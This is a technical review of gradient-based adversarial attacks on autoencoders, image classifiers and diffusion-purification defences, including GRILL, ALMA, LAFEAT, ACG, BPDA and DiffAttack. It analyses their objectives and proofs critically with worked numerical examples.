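Barrett and colleagues certify a radius for VAEs that shrinks as the Lipschitz constant of either the encoder or the decoder grows. In *GRILL*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2026) take this as a reason to attack the encoder and decoder together. Their objectives reward changes in intermediate layers as well as in the reconstruction, so part of the gradient can reach the input without passing through the later layers.

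### What output and latent attacks miss

Let $d_{\text{lat}}$ be the change in the latent representation, which the latent attack maximises, and $d_{\text{out}}$ the output distortion, which the output attack maximises. With squared $L_2$ distances, and with $J_\phi$ and $J_\psi$ as the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder at the perturbed input, the gradients are

$$\nabla d_{\text{lat}}=J_\phi^\top e_{\text{lat}},\qquad \nabla d_{\text{out}}=J_\phi^\top J_\psi^\top e_{\text{out}},$$

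where each $e$ is twice the difference between the perturbed and the clean vector. The output attack maximises the damage itself, but its gradient has to pass back through both halves. The latent attack skips $J_\psi^\top$, and with it all information about which latent changes the decoder turns into visible damage.

*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes earlier work that attacked a VAE variant in three ways, using an extra classifier that read the latent representation, the $L_2$ distance between latent representations, and the VAE's own loss at the decoder's output. Tabacof and colleagues found the $L_2$ distance between latent representations sufficient for attacking plain autoencoders, but for VAEs the KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions, worked better.

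Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, explain why a latent attack often damages the reconstruction even though it ignores the decoder. A small input change can push the encoding into a region where the VAE's latent distribution has little or no density, and nothing constrains what the decoder generates there. They also argue that some input directions distort the latent space much more than others, and that the best attack exploits this directional bias. The attack still depends on the decoder reacting badly to large latent displacements, which the earlier two-matrix example shows is not guaranteed.

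### Multiplying the two distortions

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues first published the combined objective in May 2025 as LMA (Lipschitz maximisation attack) and later renamed it latent gradient restoration, or LGR. It is the product

$$L_{\text{LGR}}=d_{\text{lat}}\,d_{\text{out}},$$

and the product rule gives its gradient two terms:

$$\nabla L_{\text{LGR}}=d_{\text{lat}}\,\nabla d_{\text{out}}+d_{\text{out}}\,\nabla d_{\text{lat}} .$$

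The second term does not pass through the decoder. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues conclude that a significant gradient remains unless both terms vanish at the same time, which lowers the risk of the attack getting stuck.

Dividing by the product, which is positive once the perturbation has had any effect, shows where this gradient points:

$$\frac{\nabla L_{\text{LGR}}}{L_{\text{LGR}}}=\frac{\nabla d_{\text{lat}}}{d_{\text{lat}}}+\frac{\nabla d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{out}}} .$$

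The attack therefore compares relative changes, so it favors losing 1% of the output distortion if the latent distortion grows by more than 1%. Multiplying all latent distances by 1,000 does not change the direction. This is an advantage over adding the two distances, where which one dominates depends on their units. Squaring both distances does not change the direction either, because it only doubles both terms on the right.

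*GRILL* gives conflicting accounts of what LGR repairs. It describes LGR in one place as a remedy for information lost in ill-conditioned encoders, and in another as a remedy for ill-conditioning in the decoder only. The formula supports the second account, since both terms contain the transposed encoder Jacobian $J_\phi^\top$.

For encoders, the latent factor can work against the stated aim. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues point out that an encoder can mask large singular values in the decoder by shrinking the directions that lead to them, and they want to steer the attack along those directions. But the latent distance grows fastest along the directions that the encoder stretches most. For example, the encoder $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ and the decoder $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,1000)$ together stretch the second input coordinate tenfold and leave the first unchanged. An attacker should therefore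 put the whole perturbation into the second coordinate, but the latent factor pulls it towards the first.

### What the product gives up in a linear network

The two-matrix example had the encoder $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,1)$ and the decoder $\mathrm{diag}(0.001,\,1)$. With squared distances and an $L_2$ budget of $c$, let $u$ be the share of the squared budget that goes to the first input. Then

$$d_{\text{lat}}=c^2(1+99u),\qquad d_{\text{out}}=c^2(1-0.9999u).$$

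Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

$$99\,(1-0.9999u)=0.9999\,(1+99u),$$

so $u\approx0.495$. The squared output distortion is then $0.505c^2$, and the plain distance is $0.71c$. The product objective thus reaches about 71% of the best output distortion, compared with 1% for the latent attack and 100% for the output attack. It splits the budget almost evenly between a direction that moves the latent representation and one that moves the image.

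A linear network cannot make the product do much worse than this. With three or more inputs, the pairs $(d_{\text{lat}},\,d_{\text{out}})$ that perturbations of length $c$ can produce form a convex region. If $(d^*_{\text{lat}},\,d^*_{\text{out}})$ is the pair with the largest product, convexity implies that every other pair satisfies

$$\frac{d_{\text{lat}}}{d^*_{\text{lat}}}+\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d^*_{\text{out}}}\le 2 .$$

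The latent ratio cannot be negative, so no perturbation's squared output distortion exceeds $2d^*_{\text{out}}$. In unsquared distance, the perturbation that maximizes the product achieves at least $1/\sqrt2$, or 70.7%, of the largest possible output distortion. The latent attack has no such lower bound, because the decoder's output may not depend on the strongest latent direction at all.

### A plateau with a competing direction

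The product can outperform the output attack only in a nonlinear network. The earlier plateau example with two inputs is such a case. Suppose its encoder maps $(x_1,\,x_2)$ to $(10x_1,\,x_2)$, and its decoder applies the sigmoid to the first latent coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1. The output attack followed the weak linear output and changed the output by only 0.05, although a change of 0.98 was possible.

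At the same starting point, $(0.001,\,0.001)$, the relative gradient is about $(1980,\,20)$ for the squared latent distance and about $(0,\,2000)$ for the squared output distance. Their sum is nearly diagonal, so normalised steps move both inputs about equally until they reach the edge of the $L_2$ budget near $(0.35,\,0.35)$. The sigmoid has begun to rise there, so the output distance now increases faster with the first input too. The search then moves along the edge to $(0.5,\,0)$ and reaches the full 0.98.

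The table compares the three objectives in the two examples, as percentages of the best output distortion.

| Example | Output attack | Latent attack | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matrices | 100 | 1 | 71 |
| Plateau with a competing output | 5 | 100 | 100 |

The product avoids the worst failure of either attack. Running both attacks and keeping the larger output distortion would also do this, and would score 100 in both rows, but it takes a second run. The product has a distinct advantage only where the attack needs the latent gradient at one stage of a run and the output gradient at another.

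### When the product makes a small gradient smaller

The claim that a significant gradient remains overlooks the factor in front of the latent term. That factor is the output distortion, which is itself tiny on a plateau. In the one-input sigmoid autoencoder, at a perturbation of 0.001 with squared distances, the values are:

| Objective | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Latent distance | $0.2$ |
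| Output distance | $4\times10^{-14}$ |
| Product | $8\times10^{-18}$ |

Here the product's gradient is about 5,000 times smaller than the gradient of the output attack it is meant to improve. This would not affect sign steps, but Adam with the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ would take only tiny steps. With plain distances, the product's gradient is about $9\times10^{-8}$, so Adam would take 90% of a full step.

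Rounding can make the product's gradient exactly zero. Suppose the decoder outputs 1 minus the sigmoid, so the clean pixel is almost white. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, but the perturbation changes the output by only $5\times10^{-9}$, so the computed output distortion is exactly zero. Both terms of the product's gradient are then zero as well, while the latent attack's gradient is still 0.2.

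A full reconstruction has thousands of pixels, and a perturbation that leaves some on a plateau usually changes others. In Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues' experiments, the mean output distortions ended between about 5 and 230, so by then the factor was enlarging the latent term. The danger is greatest early in a run that starts from very small noise.

### Every layer as an encoder: ALMA

Any layer can serve as the boundary between encoder and decoder. In a network of $K$ layers, the first $k$ can be treated as an encoder and the rest as a decoder, which gives $K-1$ possible splits. With $h_k$ as the output of layer $k$, let

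$$d_k=\Delta(h_k(x+\delta),\,h_k(x)).$$

*ALMA*, the paper from May 2025, sums the product objective over all splits:

$$L_{\text{ALMA}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} w_k\,d_k\,d_{\text{out}} .$$

The weight $w_k$ decreases as layer $k$'s condition number increases, so the attack relies mostly on well-conditioned layers. The ordinary latent attack on NVAE already targets all of its latent layers jointly, so attacking several layers together was not entirely new.

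The gradient of $d_k$ passes back through layers 1 to $k$ and not through any later layer:

$$\nabla d_k=2\,J_1^\top\cdots J_k^\top\,\big(h_k(x+\delta)-h_k(x)\big)$$

for squared $L_2$ distances. If layer 7 of ten wipes out the error signal from the output, the terms for layers 1 to 6 are unaffected. The terms for layers 7, 8 and 9 still pass through the bad layer. The weights do not reflect this, because $w_8$ depends on the condition number of layer 8 alone and stays high if that layer is healthy.

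The sum also cannot compensate for an ill-conditioned first layer. Every term contains $J_1^\top$, so whatever that layer removes is missing from the whole gradient.

Weighting by condition number can also suppress the term most relevant to the reconstruction. DiffAE's badly conditioned layer is the last layer of its encoder, whose output goes to the decoder. The formula would have given its term a weight of almost zero, so Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues replaced the layer's condition number with 100, a value they describe as heuristic, before rescaling the weights. Layers that reduce the dimension have a similar problem. *GRILL* defines their condition number as infinite, which, taken literally, would give them no weight, even though reducing the dimension does not by itself weaken a backpropagated gradient.

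### The lemma and the theorem

*ALMA* supports its objectives with a lemma and a theorem about a single gradient step. Let $\delta^*$ be the best perturbation, $\eta$ the step size, $g$ the gradient of the combined objective and $g_{\text{out}}$ that of the output attack. The proof for the objective with all splits starts from ill-conditioning in the decoder, which makes $g_{\text{out}}$ vanish while $g$ does not, and concludes that

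$$\|\delta^*-(\delta+\eta g)\|\le\|\delta^*-(\delta+\eta g_{\text{out}})\| .$$

A step on the combined objective ends at least as close to the best perturbation as a step of the output attack. A similar argument, for ill-conditioning anywhere in the network, leads to the same conclusion when the combined objective is compared with the latent attack. The proof leaves out the weights $w_k$.

The premises do not imply the conclusion. If $g_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the output attack stays where it is, and squaring both sides reduces the inequality to

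$$g^\top(\delta^*-\delta)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{2}\|g\|^2 .$$

The gradient $g$ has to point towards $\delta^*$, and the step must be short enough not to overshoot. A nonzero gradient can still point away from $\delta^*$. An ill-conditioned decoder also does not necessarily make $g_{\text{out}}$ vanish, because one small singular value removes only one component of the error signal.

A decoder with a single ReLU gives a counterexample. Let the encoder compute $z=10x$ and the decoder output $\min(z,1)$, which is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$. With a clean input of 0 and a budget of 0.5, the best perturbation is $-0.5$, which changes the output by 5. At a perturbation of 0.2, the output is 1 and its gradient is zero, but the latent term of the product has a gradient of 40. A step with $\eta=0.001$ therefore increases the perturbation to 0.24, and its distance from the best perturbation grows from 0.70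 to 0.74. If the attack continues, it ends at 0.5, where the output has still changed by only 1.

*ALMA* qualifies its claim with "typically" but states the inequality at the end of its proof without qualification. To make "typically" precise, the proof would need an assumption about how often the latent gradient aligns with the direction that damages the output most. Khan and Storkey's account of low-density regions suggests why the two may often align in a VAE, but it does not give a frequency.

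The surrounding argument also depends on the perturbation leaving the ill-conditioned region. In the ReLU example, the latent update instead pushes the perturbation deeper into the flat region.

Distance to $\delta^*$ is a doubtful measure of progress. On the sigmoid plateau with a budget of 0.5, moving from 0 to 0.3 covers more than half the distance to the best perturbation but changes the output by only 0.018. In a linear network, $\delta^*$ and $-\delta^*$ do the same damage, so a search converging on one moves away from the other. The inequality also describes a raw gradient step, but the attacks use Adam, which is far less sensitive to the gradient's size.

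### GRILL

The later objective, GRILL, short for gradient signal restoration in ill-conditioned layers, drops the weights:

$$L_{\text{GRILL}}=d_{\text{out}}\,S,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}d_k .$$

This is the output distortion times the plain sum of all layer distortions. The lower limit of 70.7% for linear networks holds here too, since a sum of squared layer distances behaves like a single squared latent distance. (Condition-number weights survive in *GRILL* only as an ablation, next to equal and random ones.)

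Without per-layer weights, the layers with the largest activations dominate $S$. If every activation changes by 0.1, a convolutional layer with 65,536 activations contributes 655 to a sum of squared distances, while a latent layer with 128 contributes 1.3. The sum also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function and all condition numbers unchanged, but it increases that layer's squared distance 100-fold and changes the gradient that GRILL follows.

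The choice of distance can reduce this imbalance. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use the $L_2$ distance, the Wasserstein distance (how far one set of values must move to match another), and cosine dissimilarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Cosine dissimilarity never exceeds 2, so no layer can dominate the others just because its values are large. They exclude the KL divergence because most intermediate layers do not output probability distributions.

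The attacks on NVAE and DiffAE target only the encoder because decoding takes so much computation. Without a reconstruction, $d_{\text{out}}$ cannot be computed, and the paper does not specify what replaces it. If the replacement is the latent distance, the attack does not use the decoder and can miss whatever a latent attack misses.

### The algorithm

The universal version of GRILL looks for one perturbation for a whole set of images. It starts by drawing every coordinate at random between $-1$ and 1 and rescaling the result so that its largest entry equals the $L_\infty$ budget $c$. It then repeats the following steps for each batch:

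1. Add the current perturbation to every image in the batch.
2. Pass the clean and the perturbed images through the network, keeping the output of every layer.
3. For each layer, add up the distances between clean and perturbed activations over the batch. Do the same for the reconstructions.
4. Add the layer totals together and multiply the result by the reconstruction total.
5. Backpropagate this loss to the perturbation and take an Adam step.
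6. Rescale the perturbation so that its largest entry is again exactly $c$.

A sample-specific attack runs the same loop on a single image. One backward pass is enough for all the layers, because backpropagation adds each layer's own error signal to the gradient from the later layers.

This version always uses the full budget, whereas the one in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders* starts from much smaller noise and clips. Starting at full size gives a larger first gradient but hardly helps the attack cross a plateau. In an image with 12,288 coordinates, random noise has a component of about $0.6c$ along any given unit direction. Along a pattern spread evenly over the image, the budget allows a component of up to $111c$, so the noise provides only about half a percent of the maximum.

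Rescaling also brings coordinates to the edge of the budget more slowly than clipping. If one coordinate oversteps the edge by $\eta$, the algorithm multiplies every coordinate by $c/(c+\eta)$. With a budget of $c=0.05$ and full Adam steps of $10^{-4}$, a coordinate that starts at half the budget and keeps moving outward reaches the edge after 250 steps with clipping, but is only at 93% of the budget after 1,000 steps with rescaling.

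### What the output factor contributes

GRILL's gradient is parallel to

$$\frac{\nabla S}{S}+\frac{\nabla d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{out}}} .$$

If $\nabla d_{\text{out}}$ is zero while $d_{\text{out}}$ is not, only $\nabla S/S$ remains. Maximising $S$ alone, or $S+d_{\text{out}}$, then gives a gradient in exactly the same direction. The output factor therefore has no effect for a single input when the update depends only on the gradient's direction or signs. GRILL was designed for this situation, in which it is an attack on the summed layer distances.

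The output term stops affecting the attack direction only if its gradient is small relative to its value, and a tiny absolute gradient does not guarantee that. On the sigmoid plateau, the output gradient is $4\times10^{-14}$ and the squared output distortion is $2\times10^{-17}$. Their ratio is about 2,000, the same as for the latent distance, so both terms contribute equally to the direction. The output term loses its influence when the reconstruction has already changed a lot and further changes to the input have no effect on it, for example because pixels have saturated at black or white.

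A constant output factor cancels in Adam's step, but a changing one can still affect it. The step's numerator averages roughly the last ten gradients and its denominator roughly the last thousand squared gradients, so a growing factor makes the latest gradient large compared with the older ones in the denominator. If the gradient keeps its direction while the output factor grows by 1% per step, Adam's step is about 2.6 times its normal length after 500 steps. If the gradient changes direction, the growing factor also gives more weight to the latest directions.

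GRILL's algorithm adds up the distances across a batch before multiplying them, so it doesn't give more weight to images with larger output distortion, which could change the gradient's direction. Suppose two images have layer-sum gradients of $(2,\,-1)$ and $(-1,\,1)$, output distortions of 1 and 9, and vanishing output gradients. GRILL multiplies the combined gradient $(1,\,0)$ by 10, which leaves its direction unchanged. Multiplying each image's distances before adding would give $(-7,\,8)$, which reverses the sign of the first coordinate.

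The weighting still matters across batches, because Adam averages gradients from successive batches. If the two images arrive in separate batches, Adam averages $(2,\,-1)$ and $(-9,\,9)$, and the first coordinate reverses. The effect is small when batches are large and similar. If output distortions vary by 20% from image to image, the totals for random batches of 100 images vary by about 2%, and GRILL's path stays close to that of the plain layer sum while the output gradient is negligible.

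## Other ways to recover a useful search direction

GRILL rewards changes in hidden layers because the gradient from an autoencoder's output may be uninformative. Some attacks on classifiers use hidden layers for the same reason. Other attacks keep the loss at the output and change how the search uses the gradients or how the backward pass computes them.

### Small classifiers on hidden layers

A distance between hidden activations does not show which changes affect the label. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT* (2021), therefore trained a small classifier on each hidden layer of the network under attack, whose own weights stayed frozen. Each small classifier averages every feature channel over the image and computes logits from the averages with one linear layer. The attack then mixes the logits of one hidden layer with those of the output:

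$$z=(1-w)\,\frac{z_{\text{out}}}{m_{\text{out}}}+w\,\frac{z_{\text{hid}}}{m_{\text{hid}}},$$

where each $m$ is the correct logit's lead over the strongest wrong one. Dividing by the lead is the rescaling that Yu and Xu later used in their MIFPE loss. The attack takes sign steps on the cross-entropy of $z$, with a step size that falls linearly from twice the budget towards zero. It repeats the run with several values of $w$, and sets $w$ to zero at any step where the hidden classifier is already wrong. In most models, the best hidden layer to attack was the second-to-last residual block.

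In a preliminary experiment, the attack targeted only the hidden classifier, not the output. The resulting images often fooled the whole network when tested on seven defences with high reported accuracy under PGD. The hidden features could therefore be unstable even when the loss at the output was flat.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences under attack at an $L_\infty$ budget of about 8/255. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks. PGD needs at most 100 forward passes per image, AutoAttack 8,300, and the two versions of LAFEAT 6,000 and 100,000.

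| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT, short | LAFEAT, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50 | 53.08 | 52.98 | 52.94 |
| MMA training | 47.29 | 40.21 | 39.84 | 39.74 |
| Feature scattering | 69.01 | 36.64 | 36.02 | 35.94 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.16 | 11.09 |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The gap between PGD and LAFEAT is large for the last three defences, but AutoAttack closes most of it without using any hidden layer. On 12 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the short version of LAFEAT improved on AutoAttack by less than 0.2 percentage points.

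Yu, Gao and Xu also switched the attack's components on and off across 14 defences. Adding the hidden layer to any combination lowered the average accuracy more than adding any other component did. However, PGD had overstated the accuracy of half of these defences by 19 points or more, and that half dominates the average. The hidden-layer component also includes the search over $w$, which gives the attack several attempts at each image.

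A network with ordinary adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison. Its accuracy was 47.06% under PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without hidden layers, and 41.05% under LAFEAT with them. Hidden layers therefore account for only 0.16 of the roughly 6 percentage points by which LAFEAT lowered accuracy further than PGD. They seem to help most where the output gradient is misleading, and very little elsewhere.

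Yu and colleagues, who include two of LAFEAT's inventors, write in their 2025 analysis of rounding errors that LAFEAT and ensemble attacks require a lot of computation. They also cite research showing that such attacks still overestimate the robustness of defences that combine several networks.

### When later layers discard the change

A hidden classifier learns which features predict the label, but the later layers may not use the same features. Suppose an input $x$ with clean value 0 produces two hidden features, $a=0.5+x$ and $b=0.5-x$. The hidden classifier's lead for the correct label is $4a+b=2.5+3x$. The later layers discard $a$, so the network's lead is $b=0.5-x$.

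With a budget of 1, an attack on the hidden classifier moves to $x=-1$. The hidden lead there is −0.5, so the hidden classifier is wrong, but the network's own lead has grown from 0.5 to 1.5. To fool the network, the attack needed to move in the opposite direction, to $x=1$. LAFEAT would drop the hidden term once the hidden classifier failed, and the output gradient could then steer the search back. But the hidden term was meant for cases where the output gradient is uninformative, and in those cases the attack stays at $x=-1$.

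Feature-disruption losses carry a similar risk. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (Zhou, 2021) creates adversarial examples by maximising the change in class activation features, which are hidden features weighted by their relevance to a class. This weighting should reduce the risk, because it favours features that the classifier uses. The paper uses these examples to train a network that removes adversarial noise, not to estimate robustness more tightly. Other feature-space attacks aim to make a perturbation computed on one network also fool another. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes one that moves an image's features towards those of a target class.

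*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable even when the networks resist attacks on their inputs. An attacker who controls only the input can exploit this weakness only if the earlier layers can turn a small input change into the required hidden change. The paper's attack through hidden layers performed about as well as PGD, which suggests that much of the hidden weakness could not be exploited through small input changes.

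### Conjugate gradients

PGD can also make slow progress when its gradients are accurate. Take the elongated hill

$$f(x_1,x_2)=-\tfrac12\,(100x_1^2+x_2^2),$$

whose top is at the origin, and start at $(1,\,100)$. Steepest ascent follows the gradient, here $(-100,\,-100)$, as far as $f$ keeps rising, and arrives at $(-0.98,\,98.02)$. The next step returns the first coordinate to the positive side. Each step shrinks both coordinates by only 2%, so the search zigzags across the ridge and needs about 230 steps to get 100 times closer to the top.

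The conjugate gradient method corrects each gradient with the previous direction. Let $g_k$ be the gradient at step $k$ and $s_k$ the search direction, with $s_0=g_0$. Then

$$y_{k-1}=g_{k-1}-g_k,\qquad \beta_k=\frac{-g_k^\top y_{k-1}}{s_{k-1}^\top y_{k-1}},\qquad s_k=g_k+\beta_k s_{k-1}.$$

In the example, the second gradient is $(98.02,\,-98.02)$ and $\beta_1$ is 0.961, so the second direction is $(1.94,\,-194.1)$. This direction points at the maximum, so the search reaches it on the second step. On a quadratic with $n$ inputs, the method needs at most $n$ steps if each step has the best possible length.

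Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, built an attack on this formula, which they call Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). They argue that ill-conditioned problems sometimes weaken attacks based on steepest ascent. ACG updates the input by

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(s_k)\big).$$

It takes its step size $\eta_k$ from APGD's rule, which starts at twice the budget and halves the step when progress stalls.

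The sign function discards the ratio of 1 to 100 between the coordinates of the conjugate direction, which was most of what made that direction useful on the hill. The signs of $(1.94,\,-194.1)$ are $(1,\,-1)$, the same as those of the plain gradient $(98.02,\,-98.02)$. In a rotated example the signs might differ, but the method would still lose its guarantee of reaching the top in $n$ steps.

### What the experiments credit

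Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 published robust models: 42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet. Both attacks used the logit margin and five starts of 100 steps. ACG had the higher success rate on 63 models. On one CIFAR-10 model with MMA training, the rate rose from 49.67% to 55.77%. On the other models the gain was at most 1.18 percentage points, and the median was just under half a point. However, ACG often needs less compute to reach the same success rate, because a step takes about as long as an APGD step, and one start of ACG matched or beat five starts of APGD on about three-quarters of the models.

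ACG's largest gain was on the MMA model, where its success rate still corresponds to an accuracy of about 44%. LAFEAT brought a model with MMA training lower, to about 40%, though the two tests may have used different copies of the model.

The paper's analysis suggests that ACG succeeds by searching more widely rather than by making better progress along a ridge. An attack that uses the logit margin always pushes towards the wrong class with the highest logit. On CIFAR-10, this class changed at least once during the attack for 42.47% of images under ACG and 1.36% under APGD. The two attacks ended up pushing towards different classes for 96.14% of the images that only ACG fooled.

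In a further experiment on the MMA model, the attack switched between the two kinds of direction partway through. Its success rate was 55.77% to 55.84% when it used conjugate directions only while the steps were large, and 49.66% to 50.85% when it used them only after the steps had become smaller. This suggests that conjugate directions don't help by following a narrow ridge to its top, since that should have mattered late in the search too.

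The sign of $\beta_k$ also seems to matter. Standard versions of the method often replace negative coefficients with zero, which makes convergence easier to prove. When Yamamura and colleagues did this, the success rate on the MMA model fell from 55.77% to 50.68%, and on two other models it dropped slightly below APGD's. A negative coefficient subtracts the previous direction and can turn the search around. This is probably a poor way to climb towards one local maximum of the loss, but it may help the search find a different one.

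### Curvature and conditioning

The hill is ill-conditioned because its curvature, given by the second derivatives of the loss, is 100 times stronger along one axis than along the other. An ill-conditioned layer instead has uneven first derivatives. Either kind of ill-conditioning can occur without the other. If the input passes through an identity layer to the hill, the layer has condition number 1 and the curvature has condition number 100. If it passes through the layer $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.01)$ to a linear loss, the layer has condition number 1,000 and there is no curvature.

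The two coincide for the squared output distortion of a linear network, where the condition number of the curvature is the square of the weight matrix's condition number. But small singular values do not weaken an attack that maximizes this distortion, as the power-iteration example showed.

Each conjugate direction $s_k$ is a weighted sum of the gradients computed so far, so if a layer removes some component from all of those gradients, $s_k$ lacks it too. Conjugate directions can help only when successive gradients contain the needed information and plain gradient ascent uses it badly.

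### Keeping the coefficient under control

A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe et al., 2024), found that the size of $\beta_k$ was usually below 10 but reached about 500 at some steps. At such a step, the new direction is almost entirely a multiple of the old one. Since the attack uses only the sign of each component, it repeats its last move, or reverses it if $\beta_k$ is negative. Repeating a move is useless for pixels already at the edge of the budget, because the projection undoes it.

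The usual loss makes such spikes likely. As long as no unit in a ReLU network switches on or off, the logit margin is linear in the input and its gradient is constant. If no unit switches between two steps, $y_{k-1}$ is zero, the formula becomes $0/0$, and ACG sets $\beta_k$ to zero. If only a few units switch, $y_{k-1}$ can be small or nearly orthogonal to $s_{k-1}$, and the resulting small denominator can make $\beta_k$ very large.

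The new version, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), compares $|\beta_k|$ with the average of $|g_k/s_{k-1}|$ over the coordinates. If $|\beta_k|$ is larger, ReACG recomputes $\beta_k$ from gradients divided by their lengths, and uses the result if it is smaller in absolute value. It also delays the first possible halving of the step size from 22% to 43% of the run, a setting the researchers found by automated search.

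ReACG was stronger than both APGD and ACG on 28 of 30 robust models with the DLR loss and on 25 with the logit margin. The improvement over ACG was never more than 0.44 percentage points. On one CIFAR-10 model that combines two networks, plain APGD beat both conjugate-gradient attacks with either loss. Part of the improvement may come from ReACG's new step sizes, which are unrelated to conjugate directions.

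### Replacing a layer's derivative

If the backward pass itself is at fault, an attacker can change it and leave the forward pass alone, as surrogate gradients do for spiking networks. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to any troublesome layer. If $G$ is the Jacobian of a smooth function that approximates layer $k$, the search follows

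$$J_1^\top\cdots J_{k-1}^\top\,G^\top J_{k+1}^\top\cdots J_K^\top e$$

instead of the true gradient. For a layer that returns roughly its own input, such as a filter that removes noise, the simplest choice is $G=I$.

Default Adam stalls on the earlier sigmoid plateau when started at 0.001, because the gradient there is about $4\times10^{-14}$. Replacing the sigmoid's slope with its maximum, one quarter, raises the gradient to about $9\times10^{-8}$. Adam then takes 90% of a full step and crosses the plateau.

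But BPDA does not change the error signal, which still comes from the real forward pass, so an attack that starts at −0.001 still moves in the wrong direction. In the version with a second, weak linear output, the second input's gradient at the start is still about 200 times larger than the first's, and both raw and normalised steps still follow it.

BPDA also depends on a good approximation. If $G$ has the wrong sign for some coordinate, every step in that coordinate goes the wrong way, and more steps do not help. A failed BPDA attack may therefore be due to a poor approximation rather than a robust network.

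### Favouring skip connections

Wu and colleagues proposed a smaller change to the backward pass in *Skip Connections Matter* (2020). Where the true backward pass multiplies the error signal by $I+A^\top$, with $A$ as the Jacobian of the layers that the skip connection bypasses, their method uses

$$I+\gamma A^\top,\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1,$$

so a smaller $\gamma$ gives the skip connection more weight relative to those layers.

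This can make an uneven backward pass more even. If ten blocks all have $A=\mathrm{diag}(9,\,0)$, the true backward pass stretches the first coordinate by a factor of $10^{10}$ relative to the second. Setting $\gamma=0.2$ reduces that factor to about 30,000. But it does nothing for layers whose gradients vanish. If $A$ is close to zero, the true and modified backward passes both leave the error signal almost unchanged.

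The altered gradient can also have the wrong sign for the network under attack. With $A=\mathrm{diag}(-3,\,0)$, the true factors are $-2$ and $1$, but with $\gamma=0.2$ they become $0.4$ and $1$. The first coordinate of the gradient changes sign, so a small sign step in that coordinate lowers the loss. Such errors may matter less in transfer attacks, which provide the main evidence for the method, because the attacker wants a direction that works on a second network and the first network's exact gradient is only a guide to it. Better transfer does not show that the method finds stronger white-box attacks.

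### Long diffusion chains

With diffusion-based purification, gradient attacks must backpropagate through a very long computation. The defence adds random noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model in up to hundreds of steps, and passes the cleaned image to a classifier. Each step runs a network with tens of layers, so the whole computation can have thousands of layers. Gradients may vanish or explode, storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, and the noise makes the gradient vary from run to run.

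Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, added a loss at intermediate steps. Let $x_t$ be the image after $t$ steps of adding noise, and $x'_t$ the matching image while the model removes it. The attack maximises

$$L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\,d(x_t,\,x'_t)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss, $d$ is a distance, and $\alpha(t)$ weights the steps. The second term pushes the reconstruction away from the image it should recover.

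The attack saves memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing one step at a time during the backward pass. This made chains of 1,000 steps practical, whereas storing the whole computation did not scale to 30. The attack also averages over several noise samples. It keeps perturbing images that are already misclassified, because the next noise sample might restore the correct label.

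The table gives the accuracy (%) of a CIFAR-10 classifier defended by two kinds of purification, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The score-based version treats the process as continuous in time, while the DDPM version uses discrete steps. SPSA and Square Attack do not use the network's gradients. The adjoint attack computes gradients by solving a second equation backwards, which works only in continuous time.

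| Attack | Score-based | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 83.37 | 81.29 |
| Square Attack | 82.81 | 81.68 |
| BPDA | 78.13 | 75.00 |
| Adjoint attack | 70.64 | – |
| DiffAttack | 46.88 | 54.69 |

The best defences other than purification kept about 65% accuracy. Purification looked better than these under the adjoint attack but fell well below them under the stronger DiffAttack.

The 24-point drop from the adjoint attack can't be attributed to the intermediate loss alone, because DiffAttack also computes gradients and handles randomness differently. The samples also seem to have been small. All 15 accuracies reported for DiffAttack in the main CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons are multiples of 1/128, as they would be with 128 images or fewer. The standard error would then be about 4 points or more, which is small compared with a 24-point drop but not with the smallest reported drop, 6.25 points.

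Kang and colleagues found that spreading the loss evenly over the steps worked better than concentrating it at either end. They contradict themselves about why, saying in one place that losses at large $t$ are less affected by vanishing gradients and in another that they are more affected. The order of computation supports the claim that they are less affected. The model starts removing noise at the largest $t$, so the gradient from there passes through the fewest steps to reach the input. But at that point $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are identical, so the distance between them is zero. Near the end of the chain there is more distortion to measure, but the gradient has to pass back through more steps.

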